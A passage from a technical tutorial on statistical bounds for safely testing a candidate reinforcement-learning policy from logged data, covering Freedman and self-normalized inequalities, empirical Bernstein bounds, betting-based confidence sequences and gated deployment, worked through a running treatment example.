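The operator can compute the inner sum for each situation but may not know how often each situation occurs. The largest inner sum is always an upper bound on the mean squared weight, but a limit on the share of difficult situations can give a much smaller bound. In the earlier trial, which assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients and 1/1,000 to a high-risk group, a candidate that always assigns the treatment has an inner sum of 5 for most patients and 1,000 for the high-risk group. If at most 1% of patients belong to that group, the mean squared weight is at most $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 14.95$. A margin of 0.10 then requires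 about 25,000 episodes, compared with 150 million under Azuma's inequality.

Averaging the inner sums over the patients who happened to arrive would underestimate the variance if too few of them were high-risk, so this shortcut is valid only if the average has its own error allowance.

### The running example

Suppose again that the operator named the candidate before batch one, that the first test approved the second policy, and that the average weighted return is 0.82 in both batches. The variance bounds add up to $1{,}000 \times 3.78 + 1{,}000 \times 1.04 \approx 4{,}818$, and no error exceeds 6. If the operator fixed $C = 4{,}818$ beforehand, the margin for all 2,000 episodes is

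$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\left(\sqrt{2 \times 4{,}818 \times \ln 20} + \frac{6\ln 20}{3}\right) = \frac{169.9 + 6.0}{2{,}000} = 0.088.$$

The lower bound is 0.732, so the candidate passes. Azuma's inequality gave 0.702, and the candidate failed. Someone who knew the true variances (2.69 and 0.20) and the true cap ($6 - 0.82 = 5.18$) would get 0.752.

On batch two alone, the computable version does worse than Azuma's inequality. Its margin is 0.080 and its lower bound is 0.740, compared with a lower bound of 0.774 from Azuma's. The mean squared weight of 1.04 is about five times the true variance of 0.20 and nearly three times the 0.36 that Azuma's inequality allows for. When all weights are close to 1, most of the variance comes from the returns, but the mean squared weight is computed as if every return were 1. If the candidate equals the behavior policy, for example, the mean squared weight is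 1, although the variance of a return between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4.

A simple remedy is to use the smaller of the two variance bounds in each episode. Both bounds always hold, so delta does not have to be split between them. With variance bounds of 3.78 in batch one and 0.36 in batch two, the lower bound rises to 0.738 for the pooled data and 0.772 for batch two alone.

Fan and colleagues use another variance bound that requires only the error's range. If an error has mean zero and lies between $-g$ and $h$, its variance is at most $gh$. For a largest weight of 6, this bound is $v(6-v)$, which is at most 5 because $v$ cannot exceed 1. Even with this cruder figure, and 0.36 for batch two, the pooled lower bound is 0.727 and the candidate passes.

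### Subtracting a constant from the returns

A bigger improvement comes from the doubly robust term with a constant prediction $m$,

$$\Gamma_t = m + W_t(R_t - m).$$

With $m = 1/2$, $|R_t - m|$ is at most 1/2, so the variance is at most a quarter of the mean squared weight. That bound is at most $w/4$, which never exceeds Azuma's $w^2/4$ because the largest weight, $w$, is at least 1. The cap also falls, from 6 to 3.5 in batch one.

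With $m = 1$, the term is $1 - W_t(1-R_t)$, which is at most 1 for any weight. The variance bound is again the full mean squared weight, but the margin no longer depends on the largest weight. In the trial with the high-risk group, this reduces the number of episodes from 25,000 to about 9,000.

| Constant $m$ | Variance bound per episode (batch one, batch two) | Largest cap (batch one, batch two) | Lower bound, pooled | Lower bound, batch two alone |
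|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain weighted return) | 3.78, 1.04 | 6, 1.2 | 0.732 | 0.740 |
| 1/2 | 0.94, 0.26 | 3.5, 1.1 | 0.776 | 0.779 |
| 1 | 3.78, 1.04 | 1, 1 | 0.735 | 0.740 |

The table assumes that the weights in each batch average exactly 1, so every version has the same estimate of 0.82. The operator must choose $m$ before seeing the returns. Like other doubly robust terms, these need full coverage. Clipping the weights is unsafe with $m = 1$, because it shrinks the losses that the term subtracts.

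Even with $m = 1/2$, adding batch one to a plain average slightly lowers the bound. Predictable coefficients reverse this. If each episode gets a coefficient $h_t$ equal to one over its mean squared weight, batch one receives a 22% share. The summed variance bound is then 307, the coefficients add up to 1,226, and no weighted error exceeds 1.06. The margin is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2 \times 307 \times \ln 20} + 1.06\ln 20/3}{1{,}226} = 0.036,$$

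which gives a lower bound of 0.784. The old data now help, though not by much.

### What long trajectories require

For an episode with several decisions, the mean squared weight also depends on which situations the episode passes through. The environment determines those, so the logged probabilities of the chosen actions are not enough to bound the mean squared weight. It is sufficient to have a number $d$ that bounds the inner sum $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)^2/b_t(a \mid x)$ in every situation that could arise. Taking conditional expectations one decision at a time, from the last to the first, then shows that the mean squared weight of an episode with $T$ decisions is at most $d^T$.

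For two decisions under the first policy, the mean squared weight is 14.3 and the largest weight is 36. A margin of 0.10 takes about 9,300 episodes, or 2,500 with $m = 1/2$, compared with 194,000 under Azuma's inequality. For ten decisions, the mean squared weight is about 590,000, and the same margin would still take hundreds of millions of episodes. Freedman's inequality depends less on the range of the weights than Azuma's does, but poor overlap between the policies still makes the variance large.

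Keeping the policies close is more effective. Suppose both policies draw continuous actions from normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the means never differ by more than half a standard deviation. The mean squared weight is then at most $e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$ per decision and at most 12.2 over ten decisions. Individual weights have no upper limit, so the plain weighted return has no cap, but the version with $m = 1$ does. That version reaches a margin of 0.10 after about 7,300 episodes.

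Montenegro and colleagues apply Freedman's inequality to whole trajectories. They assume a single limit on the mean squared weight for every pair of policies the learner might use, rather than computing one from logs. A safety test based on this limit may be unreliable if the assumption is false. They mention that such a limit exists for one-dimensional normal policies whose standard deviations differ by a factor of less than $\sqrt2$. For a target fixed independently of the history, their error bound grows with the square root of the limit and shrinks with the square root of the total number of reused trajectories.

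If no credible limit exists, clipping the weights at a cap $c$ provides one. The squared clipped weight is at most $c$ times the original weight, so its mean is at most $c$. The operator can therefore set both the variance bound per episode and the cap on errors to $c$ without knowing anything about the environment. As before, the lower bound stays valid, but good candidates may fail the test.

### When approvals determine the summed variance

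The summed variance bound for plain weighted returns is 4,818 if the first test approves the second policy and 7,556 if it does not. As with the squared ranges in Azuma's inequality, the proof requires $C$ to be fixed before the data arrive.

Many papers nevertheless use the random sum in the bound. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019), for instance, gives Freedman's inequality as a bound of $2\sqrt{V\ln(2/\delta)} + M\ln(2/\delta)$ on the total error with probability $1-\delta$, where $V$ is the realized sum of conditional variances. Yuan proves in *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025) that bounds of this form cannot hold in general. In the counterexample, as in the earlier coin flips, the total stops changing once it crosses the claimed margin, and the probability that the bound fails tends to 1 as the number of steps grows.

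The usual repair is a grid. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) starts from a fixed upper limit on the summed variance and halves it repeatedly. It applies Freedman's inequality at each of $K$ levels with error probability $\delta/K$, then adds up the probabilities. Whatever the sum turns out to be, some level is at most twice as large, unless the sum falls below the smallest level. Chen and colleagues print the result as

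$$|S_n| \le \sqrt{8\max\{V_n,\ \sigma^2/2^K\}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}} + \frac43 M\ln\frac{2K}{\delta},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the fixed upper limit and $M$ now bounds the size of each error in both directions.

The number of levels appears only inside a logarithm, so the grid can cover a very wide range of variances. In the analysis of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning the values of actions, a discount factor of 0.99 means the worst-case variance can be 10,000 times the level that matters, and fourteen halvings cover that gap. The printed formula suits a theorem about growth rates, where constants matter little, but it is far too loose for a safety test, where the outcome depends on the constants.

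| Method | Margin if the second policy runs | Margin if the first continues |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only if the sum is at most 4,818 | 0.088 | No bound |
| Split delta between the two sums | 0.098 | 0.122 |
| Line tuned to 4,818 | 0.088 | 0.112 |
| Line tuned to 7,556 | 0.090 | 0.109 |
| Printed grid formula, one level | 0.203 | 0.251 |

The line from the proof is the best choice here too. It stays valid however the approvals turn out, and a poor guess of $C$ does not widen the margin much. If the actual sum differs from $C$ by a factor of two in either direction, the main part of the margin is 6% wider than with the right guess. It is 25% wider for a factor of four and 74% wider for a factor of ten.

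In a loop with many approvals, the sum may be uncertain by more than that. The operator can then compute several lines, divide delta among them and use the lowest margin. Five lines tuned to values a factor of four apart cover a thousandfold span. The main part of the margin is then at most 32% wider than if the operator had known the sum in advance. The printed formula needs ten levels for the same span and makes that part about 2.8 times as wide, partly because it bounds errors in both directions.

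If the summed variance has no upper limit, the grid has to be infinite. *Freedman's and Bernstein's Inequality* gives each successive level a smaller share of delta, so that the shares add up to less than delta. The resulting penalty grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the summed variance, but the constants are again loose, and the margin in the running example is 0.23.

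## Self-normalized bounds for unknown variance and random sample counts

Freedman's inequality requires an upper limit on the conditional variance, and the limit an operator can compute from the policies is often several times too high, as in batch two of the running example. The logged returns would give a much better estimate, but they are random, so a bound that uses them must allow for the chance that the estimate is too low.

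The number of relevant observations can also depend on earlier results. Suppose the operator wants to know how often "new" succeeds and looks only at episodes where a policy took it. There are about 600 if the first test approves the second policy, and about 200 if it doesn't. A margin derived for 600 observations fixed in advance does not strictly apply, because the count reaches 600 only when batch one went well.

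Self-normalized bounds address both unknown variance and random sample counts. A self-normalized martingale is a sum of martingale differences divided by a measure of its own variation. The classic example is Student's t-statistic of 1908, which divides the error of an average by a standard deviation estimated from the same data. Weighted importance sampling is also called self-normalized, but it changes the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights, whereas a self-normalized bound affects only the margin.

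### The method of mixtures

Let $S$ be the sum of the errors and $V$ the measure of their variation. The basic bound in de la Peña, Klass and Lai (2004), in *Self-normalized processes*, starts from the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda S - \lambda^2V/2}\big] \le 1 \quad\text{for every real } \lambda.$$

The proof of Azuma's inequality established this condition, with $V$ equal to a quarter of the summed squared ranges. The exponent is largest at $\lambda = S/V$, where it equals $S^2/(2V)$. If the condition held for this $\lambda$, $|S|$ would exceed $\sqrt{2V\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. But the condition holds only for values of $\lambda$ fixed beforehand, and $S/V$ is known only after the data are collected.

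The method of mixtures averages over $\lambda$ instead of choosing one value. If the left side of the condition is at most 1 for each $\lambda$, its average over any distribution fixed in advance is also at most 1. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\rho$, completing the square gives

$$\int e^{\lambda S - \lambda^2V/2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{2\pi}}\,e^{-\rho\lambda^2/2}\,d\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{V+\rho}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{S^2}{2(V+\rho)}\right).$$

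By Markov's inequality, the right side is below $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $S$ gives

$$|S| < \sqrt{(V+\rho)\,\ln\frac{V+\rho}{\rho\,\delta^2}}.$$

Here $V$ may be random, and only $\rho$ has to be fixed in advance. For Azuma's $V$, the mixture is also a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the bound holds simultaneously at all times.

Suppose that policies took an action 400 times, a number that earlier approvals determined. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so each one contributes at most 1/4 to $V$, and $V = 100$. With $\rho = 25$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin for the average return is

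$$\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{125\,\ln\frac{125}{25 \times 0.0025}} = 0.077.$$

The two-sided Hoeffding bound gives a margin of 0.068 for a count of 400 fixed in advance, so allowing for a random count widens the margin by about 14%. A safety test needs only a lower bound on the value, so it can average over positive $\lambda$ only. This gives a margin of 0.070, compared with 0.061 for the one-sided Hoeffding bound.

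The choice of $\rho$ matters little. The best value here is about an eighth of $V$, and using 12 instead of 25 reduces the two-sided margin only to 0.076. The straight line from Azuma's proof is tighter if the operator can predict $V$ well, because the one-sided mixture is always at least 13% wider than the margin for a known $V$. The mixture is better when $V$ is hard to predict, because it stays within 25% of that margin over a range in which the largest $V$ is about 65 times the smallest, compared with 16 times for a single line.

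### A tape of outcomes for each action

Madhow and colleagues handle random counts differently. They picture a tape for each action in each situation, filled with independent outcomes before the experiment. Whenever a policy takes the action in that situation, it receives the next outcome on the tape. Earlier results can affect how many outcomes the experiment reads from each tape, but not their values.

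For any fixed number $j$, the first $j$ outcomes are independent, so an ordinary bound applies to their average. The actual count is random, but it is between 1 and $n$, the number of episodes. If the bound for each $j$ from 1 to $n$ fails with probability at most $\delta/n$, then all $n$ bounds hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$, including the one for the actual count. This adds a factor of $n$ inside the logarithm. The table shows two-sided margins for $n = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

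| Times taken | Hoeffding, count fixed in advance | Mixture, $\rho = 25$ | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.183 | 0.238 |
| 400 | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.119 |
| 1,600 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.059 |

The tape bound is wider because the union bound treats the $n$ errors as if they never occurred together. The averages of the first 400 and the first 401 outcomes, for example, are almost the same, so they tend to be wrong together. But the tape has the advantage of working with any bound for independent data, including those that use the sample variance.

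Madhow and colleagues also describe a shortcut in which the operator keeps only the first $N$ outcomes of each action, where $N$ is the smallest count of any action. These outcomes are not always independent given $N$, although Madhow and colleagues state that they are. Suppose the operator takes action A until it first succeeds and then takes B in all remaining episodes. If $N = 3$ because A was taken three times, A's outcomes must be failure, failure, success. The shortcut is valid if the operator fixes the number to keep in advance, say 400, and reports no bound when some action has fewer outcomes. The margin is then the one for a fixed count, although an operator who tests several actions still has to divide delta among them.

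The expected count cannot replace the actual count. Madhow and colleagues construct cases in which data collection explores well with probability 1/2 and badly otherwise. The expected amount of exploration looks adequate, but for any estimator, there is at least one such case where the error exceeds 1/2 with probability above 1/4. In the running example, policies take "new" about 437 times on average, based on the earlier approximation of how often the first test passes, but the actual count is always close to either 600 or 200.

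The logarithmic term may come more from the proof method than from adaptive data collection. Madhow and colleagues compared data from a learning algorithm with "shadow" data, obtained by independently rerunning the same sequence of policies. Over 10,000 runs, the two estimates had errors of about the same size, though the adaptive data showed weak signs of a downward bias.

### Which measure of variation is allowed

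The worked case still uses the largest variance that the range allows. The obvious improvement is to set $V$ to the sum of the observed squared errors. De la Peña and colleagues show that this is valid if the errors are conditionally symmetric, meaning that, given the history, an error of $+x$ is as likely as one of $-x$.

Returns and weighted returns are rarely symmetric, and the bound can fail when they are not. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time, so a success has an error of 0.1 and a failure has an error of −0.9. In 12% of runs, the first 20 attempts all succeed. The errors then sum to 2 and their squares to only 0.2. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the mixture formula limits the sum to 1.64, so it fails in at least 12% of runs. The estimate in these runs is too high, which is the unsafe direction.

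If $V$ is the sum of conditional variances and the errors are at most $M$, the starting condition holds only for $\lambda$ between 0 and about $1/M$, and only after a small increase in $V$. A normal distribution gives weight to every $\lambda$, so the simple formula no longer applies. *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) lists a combination, due to Howard and colleagues, that works for every $\lambda$: one third of the squared errors plus two thirds of the conditional variances. It requires finite variances but no limit on the size of the errors, which helps when a few weights are very large. The operator still needs an upper limit on the conditional variances.

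### Empirical Bernstein bounds for independent data

An empirical Bernstein bound replaces the unknown variance with one estimated from the sample. For $n$ independent terms between 0 and 1 with average $\bar Y$ and sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$, Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mean is at least

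$$\bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The exact bound in the 2015 safety test by Thomas and colleagues relies on this result. For weighted returns, the operator divides every term by the largest possible weight and then multiplies the resulting bound by that weight, so the last part of the margin is proportional to the largest weight.

The proof has two steps, each with error probability $\delta/2$. The first bounds the error of the average in terms of the true variance. The second shows that the sample variance is unlikely to be far below the true one:

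$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]} \le \hat\sigma + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

Maurer and Pontil prove the second step by replacing one observation, keeping the others, and calculating how much the sample variance can fall. This comparison is not enough in an approval loop, because an early return can also change the distribution of later ones. The first step also needs changing, because the true summed variance is random in a loop.

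The bound for independent data does not cover the two batches pooled, but it remains valid within a single batch if one policy collected that batch and the operator fixed the candidate beforehand. Given the history, the episodes of batch two are independent. If their average and sample variance match the true values, the margin for that batch alone is 0.049 and the lower bound is 0.771, close to the 0.774 from Azuma's inequality.

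### Versions for martingales

Yuan gives a closed-form bound for martingale differences that uses only the observed squared errors, or the sample variance when the mean is unknown. In large samples it is tighter than Maurer and Pontil's bound. They split delta equally between the variance step and the rest of the bound, which widens the main part of the margin at every sample size, by 11% when delta is 0.05. Yuan gives the variance step only a $1/\sqrt n$ share of delta, so this widening shrinks to zero as n grows.

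The formula requires the sum of the conditional variances to be the same in every run, though other features of the distribution may depend on the past. In the running example, this sum is about 2,890 if the second policy runs and 5,380 if it doesn't. Another theorem in the paper allows the sum to vary within a band, but adds the band's width to the squared errors. Here the width is 2,490, so even after an approval, the margin is about as wide as if the first policy had continued.

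Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive an empirical Bernstein bound that allows the conditional variance to be random. The predictable plug-in bound in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, is simpler to compute. It builds on an inequality due to Fan and colleagues, which for $x \ge -1$ and $0 \le \lambda < 1$ states that

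$$e^{\lambda x - \psi(\lambda)x^2} \le 1 + \lambda x, \qquad \psi(\lambda) = -\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda.$$

For small $\lambda$, $\psi(\lambda)$ is close to $\lambda^2/2$. Let $Y_t = W_tR_t$ be the weighted return, and let $\hat Y_t$ be a prediction of it between 0 and 1, computed from earlier episodes only. The difference $x = Y_t - \hat Y_t$ is at least −1 because $Y_t$ cannot be negative. Given the history, the right side of the inequality has mean $1 + \lambda(v - \hat Y_t)$, which is at most $e^{\lambda(v-\hat Y_t)}$. Dividing by this exponential removes the prediction from the linear part:

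$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda(Y_t - v) - \psi(\lambda)(Y_t-\hat Y_t)^2}\,\Big|\,H_{t-1}\Big] \le 1.$$

The argument does not require independence, and $\lambda$ may change from episode to episode as long as the history fixes it. Multiplying the exponentials gives a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$v \ge \frac{\sum_t \lambda_tY_t - \ln(1/\delta) - \sum_t\psi(\lambda_t)(Y_t-\hat Y_t)^2}{\sum_t\lambda_t}.$$

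Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the bound for terms between 0 and 1, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended it to weighted returns from changing policies. The extension needs no upper limit on the weights, because each large weighted return also adds a large squared deviation to the margin. For any $\lambda$, the quantity $\lambda x - \psi(\lambda)x^2$ is at most 1/2, so a single extreme episode can add only a little evidence for approving a bad candidate.

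For $n$ episodes, a good choice is $\lambda_t = \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2)}$, where $\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$ estimates the variance from earlier episodes and a cap such as 1/2 keeps $\lambda_t$ below 1. A poor variance estimate widens the margin but does not invalidate the bound. Each $\lambda_t$ also acts as a predictable weight on its episode, so the operator should start a new variance estimate after each approval. Otherwise, the large variance of batch one keeps the weights on batch two too low.

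The table gives the margins for all 2,000 episodes, assuming the averages and squared deviations match their expected values. In the doubly robust version, the terms can be as low as some number $-k$, so the operator divides them by $k+1$ before applying the inequality and adjusts the result accordingly.

| Method | Margin if the second policy runs | Margin if the first continues |
|---|---|---|
| Freedman, line tuned to 4,818 | 0.088 | 0.112 |
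| Plug-in, one running variance estimate | 0.064 | 0.091 |
| Plug-in, new estimate after approval | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| The same, doubly robust with constant prediction 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The last version gives lower bounds of about 0.79 and 0.78, so the candidate passes whether or not the first test approved the second policy. The best version of Freedman's inequality in the previous section had a margin of 0.036, but it required knowing the mean squared weight under each policy. The plug-in bound requires only the logged probabilities and, for the doubly robust version, a lower limit on the terms. Its margin is random, so a run of large deviations can make a good candidate fail.

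In simulations by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, betting bounds were tighter than this one, but computing them requires a numerical search. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) keeps a closed formula and exchanges the roles of $\lambda$ and $x$ in Fan's inequality.

### Bounds for several unknown quantities

A test on weighted returns involves a single sum of errors. An operator can instead estimate several quantities, such as the success chance of each action, and compute the candidate's value from them. In the running example, the value is 0.6 times the chance for "new" plus 0.4 times the chance for "usual". One-sided mixture bounds for the two actions, each at level 0.025, give the candidate a margin of 0.054 if the second policy runs and 0.084 if it doesn't.

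A vector-valued bound treats the errors jointly. Let $S$ be the vector that contains the summed error for each unknown quantity, $V$ the matrix that measures their variation, and $U$ a fixed positive-definite matrix that plays the role of $\rho$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, popularized the bound

$$S^\top(V+U)^{-1}S \le \ln\frac{\det(V+U)}{\det U} + 2\ln(1/\delta).$$

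With one unknown quantity, this is the mixture bound above. Chugg and Ramdas point out that de la Peña and colleagues had obtained it much earlier. In the running example, if the second policy runs, the diagonal entries of $V$ are 150 for "new" and 350 for "usual". With 25 on the diagonal of $U$, the right side is 10.6, and the candidate's margin is 0.047. If the first policy continues, the margin is 0.084, the same as with separate bounds.

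The bound holds for every combination of the unknown quantities at once, so the operator may choose the candidate after looking at all the data. The margin widens as the number of quantities grows. With 20 actions, each taken 100 times, the margin for any one action is 1.7 times as wide as a separate bound for that action would give.

A safety test needs a vector-valued bound when a model predicts returns from features such as age and dose, because each episode provides information about several coefficients at once. The test may need such a model if there are too many situations to estimate the return in each one separately. A test of one candidate policy fixed in advance can use weighted returns instead, which don't require a model or a vector-valued bound.

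Like Azuma's inequality, the 2011 bound uses the largest variance that the range allows. For an action that succeeds 99% of the time, this is 25 times the true variance, so the margin is about five times too wide. Ziemann (2024), in *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales*, explains why the usual remedy is difficult. A Bernstein-type condition holds only for limited values of $\lambda$, and averaging a normal distribution over a limited region has no convenient formula. Ziemann uses uniform distributions over ellipsoids instead. The resulting bound depends on the largest conditional variance, but only after enough data have accumulated in every direction. With 20 actions, bringing the variance term to 11% above the ideal takes at least about 220 observations of each action.

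Earlier Bernstein-type bounds also contained a separate factor for the number of unknown quantities. Several results from 2025 remove it, including those of Chugg and Ramdas and those in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales* (Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub, 2025). These bounds are called "dimension-free" because they lack this factor, but the determinant can still grow with the number of quantities. The improvement matters most when a model has very many features but the data vary mainly along a few directions. Chugg and Ramdas also give the first dimension-free bound of this kind that estimates the variance from the data. Their general bound is infinite until the data cover every direction. In a simulation with 20 dimensions, an older bound was tighter for samples smaller than about 200.

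Akhavan and colleagues apply their result to logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes between 0 and 1, where the inputs may depend on earlier results. But the constants in their bound are too large for a small safety test. In the running example, their printed formula gives a margin of about 0.51 even with the best $\rho$, compared with 0.047 for the 2011 bound. They note that a longer proof would give much better constants.

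All bounds on model coefficients assume that the model has the right form. If a treatment helps young patients and harms old ones, but the model has only one coefficient for the treatment, the interval can become very narrow around the wrong value. Weighted returns avoid this problem because they do not rely on such a model.

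## Testing while data accumulate: confidence sequences and gated deployment

Collecting more data and retesting a candidate that narrowly missed the threshold breaks the guarantee of a fixed-sample bound. Such a bound is wrong with probability at most $\delta$ at one sample size chosen in advance. An operator who tests at several sizes and stops at the first pass gives a bad candidate several chances to pass.

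Under a normal approximation, a candidate whose value is barely below the threshold passes a single test at level 0.05 in 5% of runs. If the operator tests it after 1,000 episodes and, when it fails, again after 2,000, it passes in 8% of runs. With ten evenly spaced tests, it passes in about 17%. Running each of the ten tests at level 0.005 would keep the overall error rate at or below 5%, but it would require more data than necessary because successive tests often err in the same runs. The operator would also have to know the number of tests beforehand.

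A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The operator can therefore test the candidate after every episode and stop for any reason. Several bounds in the previous sections have this property, including the straight-line boundaries from the proofs of Azuma's and Freedman's inequalities. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals together, the operator can also use the highest lower bound seen so far, provided the candidate's value does not change.

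### Betting against the threshold

The tightest confidence sequences for weighted returns come from an imaginary bettor who tries to disprove a proposed value $v$. The bettor starts with wealth 1. Before each episode, the bettor picks a bet $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/v$ using only the history, and the episode multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t(W_tR_t - v)$. After $t$ episodes the wealth is

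$$K_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^t \big(1 + \lambda_i(W_iR_i - v)\big).$$

If $v$ is the candidate's true value, $W_tR_t - v$ has mean zero given the history, so each factor has mean 1 and the wealth is a non-negative martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The operator rejects every $v$ whose wealth has reached $1/\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 20, and the operator keeps the true value with probability at least 0.95.

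A safety test needs only the bet against the threshold of 0.72. If the candidate's value is 0.72 or less, each factor in that bet has mean at most 1, so the wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The operator can approve the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

Suppose the second policy is running. A weighted return of 1.2, 0.8 or 0 then differs from the threshold by 0.48, 0.08 or −0.72, and a constant bet of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.24, 1.04 or 0.64. The table shows five episodes with this bet and with one learned from the data. The learned bet uses a formula from *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021), which divides the sum of the past differences by the total of that sum and the sum of their squares. Here the learned bet is zero when the sum of the past differences is not positive.

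| Episode | Result | Difference from 0.72 | Wealth with constant bet 0.5 | Learned bet | Wealth with learned bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "New" succeeds | 0.48 | 1.24 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | "Usual" succeeds | 0.08 | 1.29 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| 3 | Failure | −0.72 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 4 | "New" succeeds | 0.48 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | "New" succeeds | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The learned bet does badly here because two early successes made it too large. This slows the test but does not affect its validity, since each factor has mean 1 when $v$ is the true value, provided the bet depends only on past data.

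The size of the bet determines how soon a good candidate passes. For the candidate with value 0.82, a bet of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.05 per episode on average, but typical growth is only 2.1% because a 36% loss more than cancels a 24% gain. The wealth reaches 20 after about 146 episodes on average. The best constant bet, about 0.42, takes about 140 episodes, while a small bet of 0.1 takes about 340. A bet of 1 is allowed, but the wealth then shrinks by about 5% in a typical episode, and the candidate will probably never pass.

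When the candidate's value exceeds the threshold by a small gap $g$, the best bet is roughly $g/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weighted return, and the test takes roughly $2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/g^2$ episodes. The variance is much larger under the first policy, where the best constant bet is about 0.045 and the test takes about 1,500 episodes. The test based on Azuma's inequality needed 216 episodes from the second policy or 5,393 from the first for a margin of 0.10, and it could be run only once.

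An operator who does not know which bet to use can divide the starting wealth among several strategies, because an average of martingales is also a martingale. With two strategies, the total is always at least half the wealth the better one would have produced alone. In the example, this adds at most about 30 episodes. Karampatziakis and colleagues use the same method to combine a version that includes a model of the returns with one that does not, in case the model is poor.

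When the goal is a whole interval instead of a single threshold, the bets should shrink over time so that the interval keeps narrowing. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest replacing $n$ with $t\ln(1+t)$ in the previous section's formula for $\lambda_t$. With a variance of 0.20, the bet is about 0.26 at episode 100 and 0.07 at episode 1,000.

### Why large weights need no cap

A weighted return cannot be negative, so the worst result in any episode multiplies the wealth by $1 - \lambda_t v$, whatever the weights are. A very large weight can only increase the wealth, and the mean of the factor stays at 1 because such weights are correspondingly rare. The lower bound therefore holds even if the weights are unbounded. For an upper bound, the operator can bet on $W_t(1-R_t)$, which is also never negative, against $1-v$.

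A single episode can decide the test if its weight is large. In the earlier trial, high-risk patients receive the new treatment with probability 1/1,000, so a candidate that always assigns it gives each treated patient in that group a weight of 1,000. With a bet of 0.1, one success among them multiplies the wealth by about 101, which is enough to approve the candidate from a wealth of 1. The error probability is still at most 5%, however large the weight, if the logged probability is correct. But if the true probability was 1/100, the weight is ten times too large and the approval may be due to the logging error. The closed formula from the previous section reduces this risk because it limits how much evidence one episode can add.

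Knowing the largest weight can still help. The main method of Karampatziakis and colleagues places a second bet on $W_t - 1$, which also has mean zero, and needs a known cap on the weights to keep the wealth non-negative with both bets. If actions with large weights happened to be rarer than expected, the average weight is below 1, and the second bet uses this to correct the estimate. In simulations with 1,000 sequences of 100,000 observations, the error rate with both bets approached the allowed 5%, while the method with one bet was more cautious than necessary. The method is fast because it tracks a quadratic lower bound on the logarithm of the wealth. It took 32 seconds for 500,000 observations, while optimizing the wealth exactly took more than four hours.

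### Gated deployment

Karampatziakis and colleagues use confidence sequences for what they call gated deployment. The candidate policy stays in staging while the current policy keeps collecting data. After each observation, the operator updates a confidence sequence for the candidate's value minus the current policy's. If the lower bound rises above zero, the candidate replaces the current policy. If the upper bound falls below zero, the operator discards the candidate.

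The current policy's value is the mean of the unweighted returns, so the wealth factor for a proposed difference $d$ is $1 + \lambda_t(W_tR_t - R_t - d)$. Testing the difference can take far fewer episodes than bounding the candidate's value, because the same return enters both terms and most of its variation cancels. In the running example, the candidate is only 0.02 better than the second policy. With the best constant bets, the test of the difference takes about 490 episodes. Showing that the candidate's value exceeds 0.80 takes about 3,100, even if the operator knows that the second policy's value is exactly 0.80.

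The published experiment treats image classification as a decision problem. A policy assigns one of ten labels to a handwritten digit and receives a reward of 1 if the label is correct. The current policy is a linear classifier, and the candidate is a more flexible one. At a delta of 0.01, the gate approved the candidate after 657 samples. A direct comparison that deployed both policies needed 440 samples, 220 from each. The gate needed about 50% more data, but it did not use the candidate to label any images before approving it. The direct comparison would have used the candidate for 220 decisions even if it had been the worse policy.

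However, to keep all weights at or below 100, the current policy had to choose a label at random in a tenth of cases, and these choices were usually wrong. They also inflated the candidate's lead of about 0.17 beyond the difference between the two classifiers, since the gate evaluated the candidate without any random choices. A system that already randomizes avoids these extra errors, but one that would otherwise always take its best guess has to make them to collect the data. The reported sample sizes are rough because they come from confidence sequences averaged over five runs.

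### When the behavior policy or the value changes

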